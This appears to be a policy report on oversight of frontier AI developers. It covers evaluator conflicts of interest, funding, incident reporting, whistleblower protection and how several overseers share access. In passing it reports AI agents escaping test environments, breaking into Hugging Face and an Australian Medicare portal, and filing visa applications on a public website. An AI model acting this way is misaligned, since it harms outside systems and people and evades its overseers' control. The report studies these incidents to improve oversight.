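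Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources". In October Anthropic said it expects evaluators to be independent, which includes not owning shares in the company they evaluate. When NPR asked about Accenture's existing commercial relationship with Anthropic, Anthropic didn't respond, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that don't mention the potential conflict of interest.

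OpenAI says assessors should disclose their conflicts of interest, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. This is a weaker requirement than the letter's, since an assessor can disclose a conflict and still have it.

AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, also relies heavily on disclosure. It sets minimum operating conditions and includes questions about the evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. METR staff helped write it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Professions often write their own first rules, and nobody else knew the work as well. But no outside body enforces the standard, and evaluators who need access may hesitate to insist on it. SecureBio, for example, went ahead with its shortened test of Astra, though its disclosure let readers see that the test had been rushed.

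### The remedies

Koivula and Tlaie propose a levy that developers would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that a leading company would pay between $10 million and $50 million. METR was seeking about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work, so even the lower figure would pay for two of them.

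An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The plan is weakest at the start, because Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to convene the founding members and provide the first money. Companies that give voluntarily can also stop giving after an unwelcome report, which a legal duty to pay would prevent. A levy based on capital spending would also charge a company that rents its computers much less than one that builds data centres. Total spending on computing, rented or owned, would be a fairer basis.

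**Assignment by a regulator** removes the developer's choice of auditor, which a levy alone might not do. The European Commission can already appoint its own experts, whereas Illinois will let developers choose their auditors. A regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators, exclude those with conflicts of interest and match the rest to the work, instead of using a lottery. It could favour friendly or politically convenient evaluators, so it should publish the reasons for its choices.

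**Rotation.** Koivula and Tlaie would replace a company's assessors after a set period, as British rules require for auditors of listed companies. This limits familiarity and brings in people who may question what their predecessors accepted. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were inventing readings. A new auditor chosen by the client has the same reason to be lenient as the old one. In AI, rotation would also discard scarce knowledge, so replacing part of a team each year may be better than changing the whole organisation.

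An evaluator can refuse developers' fees without waiting for a law, but someone else then has to pay. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need "a viable business model". Donations can support a few nonprofits, but probably not regular audits of every frontier developer.

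Conflict-of-interest rules can ban a relationship or require evaluators to disclose it. Bans work well for relationships that are easy to identify, such as share ownership and consulting contracts. Disclosure suits friendships and past jobs, which are too common in a small field to forbid. Neither removes an evaluator's need to be invited back by the developer.

The table applies these remedies to three evaluators now working with Anthropic or OpenAI.

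| Remedy | Accenture at Anthropic | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | Ends direct payment, but the joint business continues | Pays for an assessment, but OpenAI could remain a customer | Reduces reliance on donors |
| Assignment by a regulator | A regulator would probably choose someone else | A regulator would probably choose someone else | Removes the fear of losing access |
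| Rotation | Limits familiarity only | Limits familiarity only | Limits familiarity, but replacements are scarce |
| Refusing fees | Unlikely for a commercial firm | Unlikely for a commercial firm | Already its policy |
| Conflict rules | The open letter's ban on other business excludes it | Depends on whether a minority stake counts as ownership | Meets the letter's conditions on business and payment; personal ties need disclosure |

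### Accenture at Anthropic

Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. The group came from a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A report that Claude was unsafe could hurt sales that both companies are working to increase.

Accenture has some advantages. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the evaluations, and Accenture can hire far more people than a nonprofit can. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the arrangement isn't exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic's fees but wouldn't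 remove its interest in selling Claude.

Accenture could separate Faculty's evaluators from the joint business group and make sure sales don't affect their pay or promotion. This would be better than nothing, but the same executives would still manage both groups. Anthropic would do better to use Accenture for internal testing and leave independent assessment to organisations that don't sell its products. If it wants Accenture to do both, it should at least let a second evaluator choose some of Accenture's tests and repeat them.

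### Goodfire at OpenAI

Goodfire's conflict is more unusual because Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, owns part of the company. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) lists Anthropic among the investors in the company's April 2025 funding round. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, praised Goodfire's research in the announcement.

It's hard to say which way this would bias an assessment. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and could benefit from a harsh report on it, but as a Goodfire shareholder Anthropic also gains if OpenAI stays a satisfied client. OpenAI may worry most about its secrets, since Goodfire's researchers will study its models during training. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has tried to influence the work or obtain information from it.

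The kind of work Goodfire does is a bigger problem. Mother Jones quotes it as planning to use its platform to "monitor training runs, debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment". An organisation that helps to repair a model isn't well placed to judge whether the repair worked. Goodfire also develops and sells the tools it will use, so finding that they had missed something important would hurt its business.

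This work could still make OpenAI's models safer. OpenAI should describe Goodfire as a technical partner rather than an independent assessor, and have someone else test the models Goodfire has worked on. Goodfire could also disclose the size of Anthropic's stake and whether it gives Anthropic any right to information. It could also help if the open letter specified how large a stake counts as ownership.

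### METR's donors

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Donors can influence an evaluator much as clients do, by giving or withholding the next grant. The bias could also be against AI companies, because METR's donors are often worried about AI and may be more impressed by alarming results.

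Having many donors would help, as would multi-year grants that can't be withdrawn because of a finding. METR could also publish how much each major donor gives and which AI companies that donor has invested in. A compulsory levy would further reduce METR's reliance on donors, but METR would have to decide whether its ban on company money allows it to accept levy funds.

Even with these measures, METR would still need AI developers to give it access. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. A regulator that guaranteed access for a fixed term, regardless of what METR reported, would do more for METR's independence than another donor could.

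## Where findings go, and how formal channels are bypassed

An evaluator with guaranteed access and secure funding can still write a report that changes nothing. Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring software doesn't cover agents that run overnight. An engineer has to confirm the fault, and someone with authority over the software has to hear about it and decide whether to stop the agents until it's fixed. Somebody should then check the repair. The finding can stall at any of these steps.

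Even an urgent alert can take time to lead to a decision. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the state's complaint, which no court has tested. The complaint alleges that during an OpenAI training run on 20 September 2026, an agent escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened.

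### Four possible recipients

The industry hasn't settled who should read an evaluator's findings. When Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture, it said there were no standards yet for how embedded evaluators should report what they find (CNBC, 2026).

| Recipient | Speed | Secrecy | Power to force a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Hours or days | Very good | Can order a repair at once, but can also ignore the finding |
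| Board committee | Days or weeks, depending on when it meets | Very good | Can question executives and press for their removal |
| Regulator | Often weeks or months | Fairly good, though a lawsuit may make evidence public | Can demand answers and seek penalties if the law allows it |
| Public | Immediate after publication, but review and redaction take time | None | No formal power, only pressure from customers, journalists and legislators |

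Management should usually hear first about a fault that an attacker could exploit, because the company's engineers have to fix it. Directors should hear too, for the same reason that internal auditors report to them. Overseers might still not use their powers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, had the authority to request an external review of the August 2026 risk report but hadn't done so.

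Regulators can learn more than the public if they can compel answers. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and then served a subpoena. According to the complaint that followed in November, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by then but had told investigators of more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, and the two totals may not cover the same things.

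A subpoena doesn't guarantee full answers either. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

### Publishing evidence or only a judgement

An evaluator who tested the monitoring software could publish that it missed 12 of 40 staged attacks and describe each attack. Readers could then decide whether the software is good enough. Or the evaluator could publish only the judgement that the software is inadequate, which reveals less to attackers and competitors but requires readers to trust the evaluator.

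Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, calls the second approach "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean this as a criticism. By his definition, an evaluator does it when a conclusion relies on facts that the report doesn't state. Publishing a fact that readers can't check, such as the 12 missed attacks, doesn't count, because readers still know what the conclusion is based on. Evaluators sometimes keep their own evidence secret too, such as the questions in a test of dangerous capabilities.

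If a company refuses access, evaluators also have to decide what to assume. Making a best guess rewards companies that hide bad results, but assuming the worst makes the assessment less accurate and easier to dismiss. Shlegeris gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a project that rates developers. The project initially gave Google a poor security rating because the company disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible.

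Reviewers can tell readers how much their conclusions depend on private evidence. At the top of its Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers therefore knew that the published evidence supported most of the argument. Such a statement helps readers allow for missing evidence, but it doesn't help them detect false evidence. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report relied heavily on the company's answers, and METR said its methods wouldn't withstand a developer trying to game the review.

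Evaluators should publish their evidence unless it would help an attacker or reveal a real trade secret. When they can publish only a judgement, a board committee or regulator should receive the evidence behind it. Otherwise nobody outside the evaluators' team and the company can tell whether the judgement is sound.

### METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that part of the report, using some non-public material, and published its objections.

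The weak survey of model users was only one of the problems METR raised. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, which could also be dangerous. It found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and more detailed answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that might give earlier warning of progress.

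Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but by then it also had results from its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence about a model with many outside users, but it would be weak evidence about one that a company uses only internally.

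A company could truthfully quote METR's agreement and leave out its criticism. Publishing the review made this harder, since anyone could read both.

METR updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The updated version still raises METR's main objection, that the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion.

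Anthropic handled criticism of its separate sabotage risk report in a similar way. METR (2026) reviewed the version dated 11 February, then a revised version it received on 3 March, and expected the public text to follow the revision.

In both cases METR promised another review if the final changes materially affected its opinions, but it had no power to make Anthropic repeat the survey, answer each criticism or meet a deadline. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6, so the review couldn't have delayed the launch. Anthropic chose to let METR publish, and the revisions suggest it took at least some of the criticism seriously. A less cooperative company could have accepted the review and changed nothing.

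### The Medicare breach

Bypass occurs when information or decisions go around the channel set up to carry them. A developer can bypass a channel by reporting late, reporting to the wrong office or defining an incident so narrowly that it doesn't have to report. Some of this is deliberate, but confusion can have the same effect.

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the news was slow to reach the government.

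| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review covering billions of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff noticed the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability | 88 |
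| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI sent the email reporting its own agent's intrusion to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" and explained that an OpenAI model had used it to read files and write a test file on the server. This description was accurate but incomplete. The government also caused part of the delay, because the agency took almost 36 hours to see the email and several more days to tell senior officials.

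Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He conceded that this was a mistake and that it is better to warn people "even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

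Kwon's explanation could justify a few days of checking, but OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording the breach. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The developer's duty to report is especially important because the victim may not know there is anything to report. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome this.

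### Why California didn't require a report on Hugging Face

California already had a reporting law, SB 53, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

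California said the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold in its AI safety law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A loss of control meets that threshold if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also meets it, but the law reserves that term for risks such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

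A model's deception of its developer to get around safety controls can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. Goyal and colleagues say the attack didn't trigger a report because the law excludes behaviour during evaluations and focuses on death, injury and catastrophe. Excluding evaluations makes sense when a test stays in its test environment, since evaluators provoke bad behaviour on purpose, but it makes much less sense once the agents reach someone else's servers.

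The legislature had defined the duty in SB 53 too narrowly, so OpenAI didn't have to bypass the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, says Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader earlier bill instead of vetoing it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) supports SB 53's general approach but says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

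OpenAI now wants California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That requirement would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But it might not cover Anthropic's agent filing visa applications on a public website, because the agent may not have bypassed any security or obtained anything confidential. A better definition would include any unauthorised action by an agent on an outside system. Developers could report minor cases on a short form so that officials aren't overwhelmed.

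Other reporting deadlines are shorter. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report, and the EU's Code of Practice asks for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Illinois also has incident-reporting rules, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's. Such deadlines don't speed up discovery if they start only when the developer discovers the incident. With a 15-day limit, OpenAI would have emailed Australia two weeks earlier, but it would still have taken 54 days to record the breach. Shortening that delay requires a duty to look for incidents, which is the best part of OpenAI's proposal.

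### Private dealings with officials

A developer with several possible overseers may prefer to report to the friendliest one. For example, a company might report an incident to a federal office that wants the industry to grow quickly, and the two might agree on a fix. When a state investigator asks about the incident, the company replies that the government has already dealt with it. The investigator may never learn what the federal office asked or how it judged the answers.

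The federal response to Anthropic's visa applications shows how direct these dealings can be. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, said that officials "immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk. The instruction was sensible, and no public evidence suggests that Anthropic went to federal officials to avoid a stricter agency. But the public knows about it mainly because Clayton described it in a television interview. Clayton used the case to argue for a proper reporting process.

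Officials can bypass formal channels too. A White House official who phones a developer, as Leicht suggests, might get evaluators access within hours. But if nobody records the request, a court or legislature can't later tell whether it was about safety or politics. The same applies to the informal reports that former officials say the White House has requested from CAISI's staff.

Australian ministers and their staff discussed the Medicare breach in emails and text messages, and the government released almost 100 pages of them at a senator's request. The messages show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Officials, like companies, may want to control when bad news becomes public. A dated note of each call, listing who took part and what they requested, would give legislators a record to examine without slowing an emergency response.

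### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may go outside official channels because they think managers are ignoring them, or because an outside expert can answer a question faster. An evaluator will understand a technical warning but usually can't order anyone to act on it, while a regulator may have that power but lack the expertise. A journalist can force the company to reply publicly, though the story may reveal secrets or get details wrong.

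OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response.

The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, they named the suspected leaker as Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research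 whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. Some of the researchers had used disappearing messages when they wrote to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they did so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company also says it hadn't approved Signal for this use, but that Signal wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

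The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had done wrong. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, but "talking to METR was my job", he is quoted as saying in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing his version. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

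Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem.

OpenAI hasn't published evidence that any of the three researchers leaked secrets, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. The researchers haven't shown that OpenAI used the policy violations as a pretext for punishing them for their safety work. Both accounts could be partly right, since an employee can break a messaging rule while doing useful work that managers dislike.

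The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR in November. They also feared that colleagues would stop talking to outsiders, and they say some colleagues have told them they are now afraid to. California's lawsuit separately accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it encourages open debate. Outsiders can't easily measure how many conversations no longer take place.

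Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, its remaining employees had reason to be unsure what they could say to an evaluator. In their letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers asked the company to make this clear "so that no one has to guess". OpenAI's list of approved contacts for its November assessments partly clarifies this, but mainly by limiting who may talk.

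### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower laws generally protect disclosures to particular recipients, so an employee who gives the same document to a regulator and to METR may be protected for one disclosure but not the other.

| Law | Who can claim protection | Protected recipients | Does it cover a private evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive, for breaches of the AI Act | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | The company's reporting channel, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Normally only if the company has made the evaluator its reporting channel |
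| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem | No |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Government agencies, managers and colleagues with authority to investigate | No |
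| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Employees and contractors | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people with authority inside the company | Not expressly |

The EU directive gives employees the widest choice. They can report to an authority without first telling their employer. They can go public if earlier reports produced no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. The directive lets a company appoint a third party to run its internal reporting channel, so a developer could give that role to an evaluator. But the directive's protection works through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer fired in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on it to get her job back.

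SB 53 is much narrower. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger linked to catastrophic risk. A researcher who tests models for dangerous skills may qualify, but an accountant who finds that the company has secretly cut the testing budget may not. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Employees who do qualify can sue over retaliation, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. California's general whistleblower law also covers the accountant if she reasonably believes that someone has broken a law.

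The federal bill, introduced by senators in May 2025, would protect people who report AI-related violations of federal law or serious dangers to public safety. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to remove these protections. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse unless this Congress passes it. Federal law already lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of the law. This immunity doesn't cover disclosures made only to a private evaluator.

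One reasonable argument for leaving evaluators out is that a government agency has legal duties of confidentiality, while anyone can call their organisation an evaluator, and a competitor could use a friendly one to obtain secrets. This argument applies less to embedded evaluators, because the developer has already vetted them and signed confidentiality agreements with them. Legislators could protect disclosures to any evaluator that works under such an agreement or has a government licence.

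### Rules for a reporting line

Designers can close many of these gaps without waiting for Congress, because contracts can contain most of the necessary rules.

Every serious finding should go to management and to someone management doesn't control, at the same time and in the same words. The second recipient should be at least a board committee. If the finding concerns danger to people outside the company, the contract should also let the evaluator send the full evidence to a named public authority. The company may add a reply but shouldn't edit the finding first. This rule would have made little difference to METR's public review of the February risk report, but it matters a great deal for evaluators whose reports stay private.

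**Deadlines.** The developer should send a first notice within 72 hours of recording an incident, even if it doesn't yet know the cause, and a fuller report within 15 days. Under this rule, Services Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email. The notice should go to a person on duty, who confirms it has arrived. If nobody replies within a day, the developer should telephone someone more senior. The developer should also have to search its logs regularly, since it could otherwise avoid the deadline by not looking for incidents.

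A **duty to respond** obliges a named executive to accept each recommendation and give a date for the work, or reject it and explain why. Under such a duty, Anthropic, for example, would have had to say whether it would repeat its survey with a larger sample. If the executive misses the deadline, the finding should go to the board automatically. Once a repair is made, someone outside the team that made it should check it.

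**A protected route for staff.** The company should tell all employees in writing which evaluators they may speak to, what they must not reveal and which messaging system to use. That system should keep records, but managers should need the board committee's permission to read the conversations. The contract between the developer and the evaluator should forbid retaliation and let employees enforce that term themselves.

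The committee should also review the evidence before the company dismisses anyone who has recently worked with an evaluator. In October, directors with their own lawyer could have examined the alleged violations at OpenAI without publishing any secrets. Confirming the company's account would have given the remaining staff better grounds to believe it. Otherwise, the directors could have stopped the dismissals.

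## Sharing access among several bodies

OpenAI has four outside assessors, a committee of directors that receives findings, federal officials who review its models before release, and a state attorney general who is suing it. If one of them is lenient or careless, another may catch what it misses. But several overseers can ask the same engineers the same questions, create more places from which secrets could be stolen, and let the company favour whoever is easiest to satisfy. The severity of these problems depends on how the overseers divide the access.

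### Five ways to share access

| Arrangement | Who holds the raw material | Who may act on it | How they settle disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel access | Each body, through its own accounts | Each body, under its own powers | They don't have to; each reaches its own conclusion |
| Lead body | The lead body, which passes on its findings | The lead, and others relying on its account | The lead's view prevails unless the others can demand a new test |
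| Joint team | One workspace open to staff from every body | Each body, using a common report | Negotiation, then separate reports if that fails |
| Tiers by need | The company or a custodian; each body opens only what its task requires | The body whose task covers the problem | Someone with the deepest access checks the disputed evidence |
| One audit for several regulators | The auditor, who sends its report to all of them | Each regulator, under its own law | Each regulator decides for itself and can order a follow-up |

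Parallel access gives the best protection against a captured overseer because no body depends on another's findings. It is also expensive, and each set of login accounts gives attackers another target. OpenAI's November agreements appear to provide parallel access, but the four assessors have different tasks, so often only one of them examines a given question.

Access is easier to keep secure when one lead body holds it, and this arrangement suits classified work, where few people may see the evidence. But the other bodies learn only what the lead tells them, and a regulator that has read a two-page summary but none of the logs will struggle to defend a fine in court.

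In a joint team, staff from several bodies read the same transcript on the same day, so they notice disagreements while the evidence is in front of them. They may also talk one another out of a correct minority view, so each body needs the right to publish its own report.

A designer can combine need-based tiers with any of the other arrangements. Under Anthropic's three tiers for evaluators, by contrast, the company decides when an evaluator is ready to move up. If access depended only on need, a new evaluator investigating a training run would get that run's records on the first day, while a long-trusted evaluator who tests only the public product wouldn't get them.

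A single audit saves the company the most work, but a mistake by the auditor reaches every regulator that relies on the report.

### What another overseer adds

A simple calculation helps show when another overseer is worth having. Assume a serious fault exists, each body has a 50% chance of finding it, and each has a 2% chance per year of leaking the company's secrets. If three bodies work independently, the chance that they all miss the fault is 0.5³ = 12.5%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 87.5%. The chance that at least one leaks during a year is 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%.

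Now add a 30% chance that the company has withheld the key material from all of them. Nobody can find the fault in that case, so the chance of detection can never pass 70%, however many bodies look. For n bodies, the chance of detection (D) and the yearly chance of a leak (L) are:

D = 0.7 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

L = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

| Number of bodies | Detection if the company withholds nothing | Detection with a 30% chance of withholding | Chance of a leak in a year |
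|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% | 2% |
| 2 | 75% | 52.5% | 4% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 61.3% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 67.8% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 69.9% | 18.3% |

The second and third bodies improve detection a lot. Going from three to ten raises it by less than 9 percentage points if the company may be withholding information, and triples the risk of a leak. Halving the chance of withholding to 15% would improve detection more, since three bodies would then find the fault about 74% of the time. Unannounced inspections, or the right to choose which records to see, may therefore be more useful than a fourth body.

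A captured lead body limits detection in the same way a secretive company does. If there is a 30% chance that the lead suppresses bad findings, the bodies that rely on it can detect at most 70% of faults, even if the company has been completely open.

The figures are invented, and real overseers are rarely independent. AI evaluators read the same papers, use similar tests and hire from the same few organisations. In the extreme case, three bodies run the same test and either all find the fault or all miss it. The chance of detection then stays at 50%, while the risk of a leak is still 5.9% because each body has its own passwords that could be exposed. A second overseer is most useful if it uses different methods and answers to different people.

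The same arithmetic applies when the bodies disagree. Suppose each of the three also has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a sound model. If any one of them can stop a release, they will wrongly stop 27% of sound models. If two have to agree, they will wrongly stop only about 3%, but they will catch only 50% of real faults, no more than one body would catch alone. A compromise is to let any single body trigger a short investigation but require stronger evidence to stop the release.

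### Banks with two supervisors

American banking offers unusually good evidence on what happens when two public bodies apply the same rules to the same companies. A state-chartered bank has both a state supervisor and a federal one (either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, FDIC). A 1994 law lets the two take turns examining the bank, usually every 12 or 18 months. After each examination, the supervisor rates the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble), based on its capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements.

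*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses these turns as a natural experiment, with data from 1996 to 2010. Because the supervisors rotate on a set schedule, the paper can compare how the two rated the same bank. Comparing banks under different supervisors would be misleading, because a risky bank may have picked a lenient one.

Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, and state examiners made the rest. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, which partly undid the federal decisions. On average, a bank's rating therefore got worse after each federal visit and slightly better after each state one. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest for management, probably because that part of the rating leaves the most room for judgement.

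Banks also behaved differently under each supervisor. In the months after a federal examination, they held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower returns, but their lending grew no more slowly. Some began adjusting their accounts before the federal examiners were due. If this earned them better federal ratings, the study understates how much tougher the federal examiners were.

The leniency seems to have done harm, since states with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and more of their banks failed to repay government aid after the 2008 crisis. State supervisors were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when they lacked money and trained staff. Agarwal and colleagues gave industry capture as a partial explanation in an earlier abstract, but in the 2013 version they found no support for corruption as a cause, including supervisors' hope of a later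 job at a bank.

The study also compared taking turns with simultaneous oversight, which banks had before the rotation began. Taking turns reduced paperwork, but the oversight was significantly more lenient. In the published version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) are cautious about the overall harm, writing that inconsistency "may adversely impact" how effectively regulators apply the rules.

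The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012) objected to the 2012 draft, arguing that state and federal examiners talk to each other throughout, so neither really works alone. That is probably true, but coordination should make the ratings more alike, so it doesn't easily explain why they differed so much. CSBS argued more convincingly that a harsher rating isn't necessarily more accurate. But the higher failure rates in lenient states suggest that harshness was often justified, though those states may have differed in other ways.

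*Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), a set of slides about supervision during the financial crisis, uses the same rotation. Its checks support treating the choice of examiner as close to random early in the crisis. But it relies on Agarwal and colleagues for the finding that state examiners are more lenient, so it doesn't independently confirm that finding.

The results may not fully apply to AI. Only banks with a rating of 1 or 2 were eligible for the rotation, and most were small. Still, an AI developer whose overseers took turns could prepare for the stricter overseer, as some banks did. It could also time a release for the more lenient overseer's turn, since major releases are only about 110 days apart. Giving the overseers access at the same time would make both tactics harder.

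Under the rule CSBS describes for joint examinations, both agencies decide on the findings and the rating, whichever one leads the visit. If they can't agree, each can issue its own report and rating, though this rarely happens. AI evaluators working as a joint team could adopt the same rule.

### Forum shopping and a lenient gatekeeper

Companies are forum shopping when they choose the overseer they expect to be most lenient. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of Countrywide, a large mortgage lender that changed its legal form in 2007 to come under the Office of Thrift Supervision. Its previous regulators had been examining its property appraisals more closely and had criticised a risky type of mortgage. Forum shopping works only if choosing one overseer removes another. For example, a developer could choose to face a voluntary federal review instead of a state audit only if the review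 replaced the audit.

A single gatekeeper prevents this kind of shopping but may itself be lenient. CSBS quotes the minutes of an FDIC board meeting on 23 November 2008 about a possible rescue of Citigroup. Citigroup's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), rated its access to cash at 3, although the OCC was close to having to shut the group's national banks over demands for funding. The FDIC's chair, Sheila Bair, asked how this was possible. The head of the OCC replied that the rating was essentially based on the bank's expected position after the rescue. Bair answered that the FDIC didn't rate banks that way.

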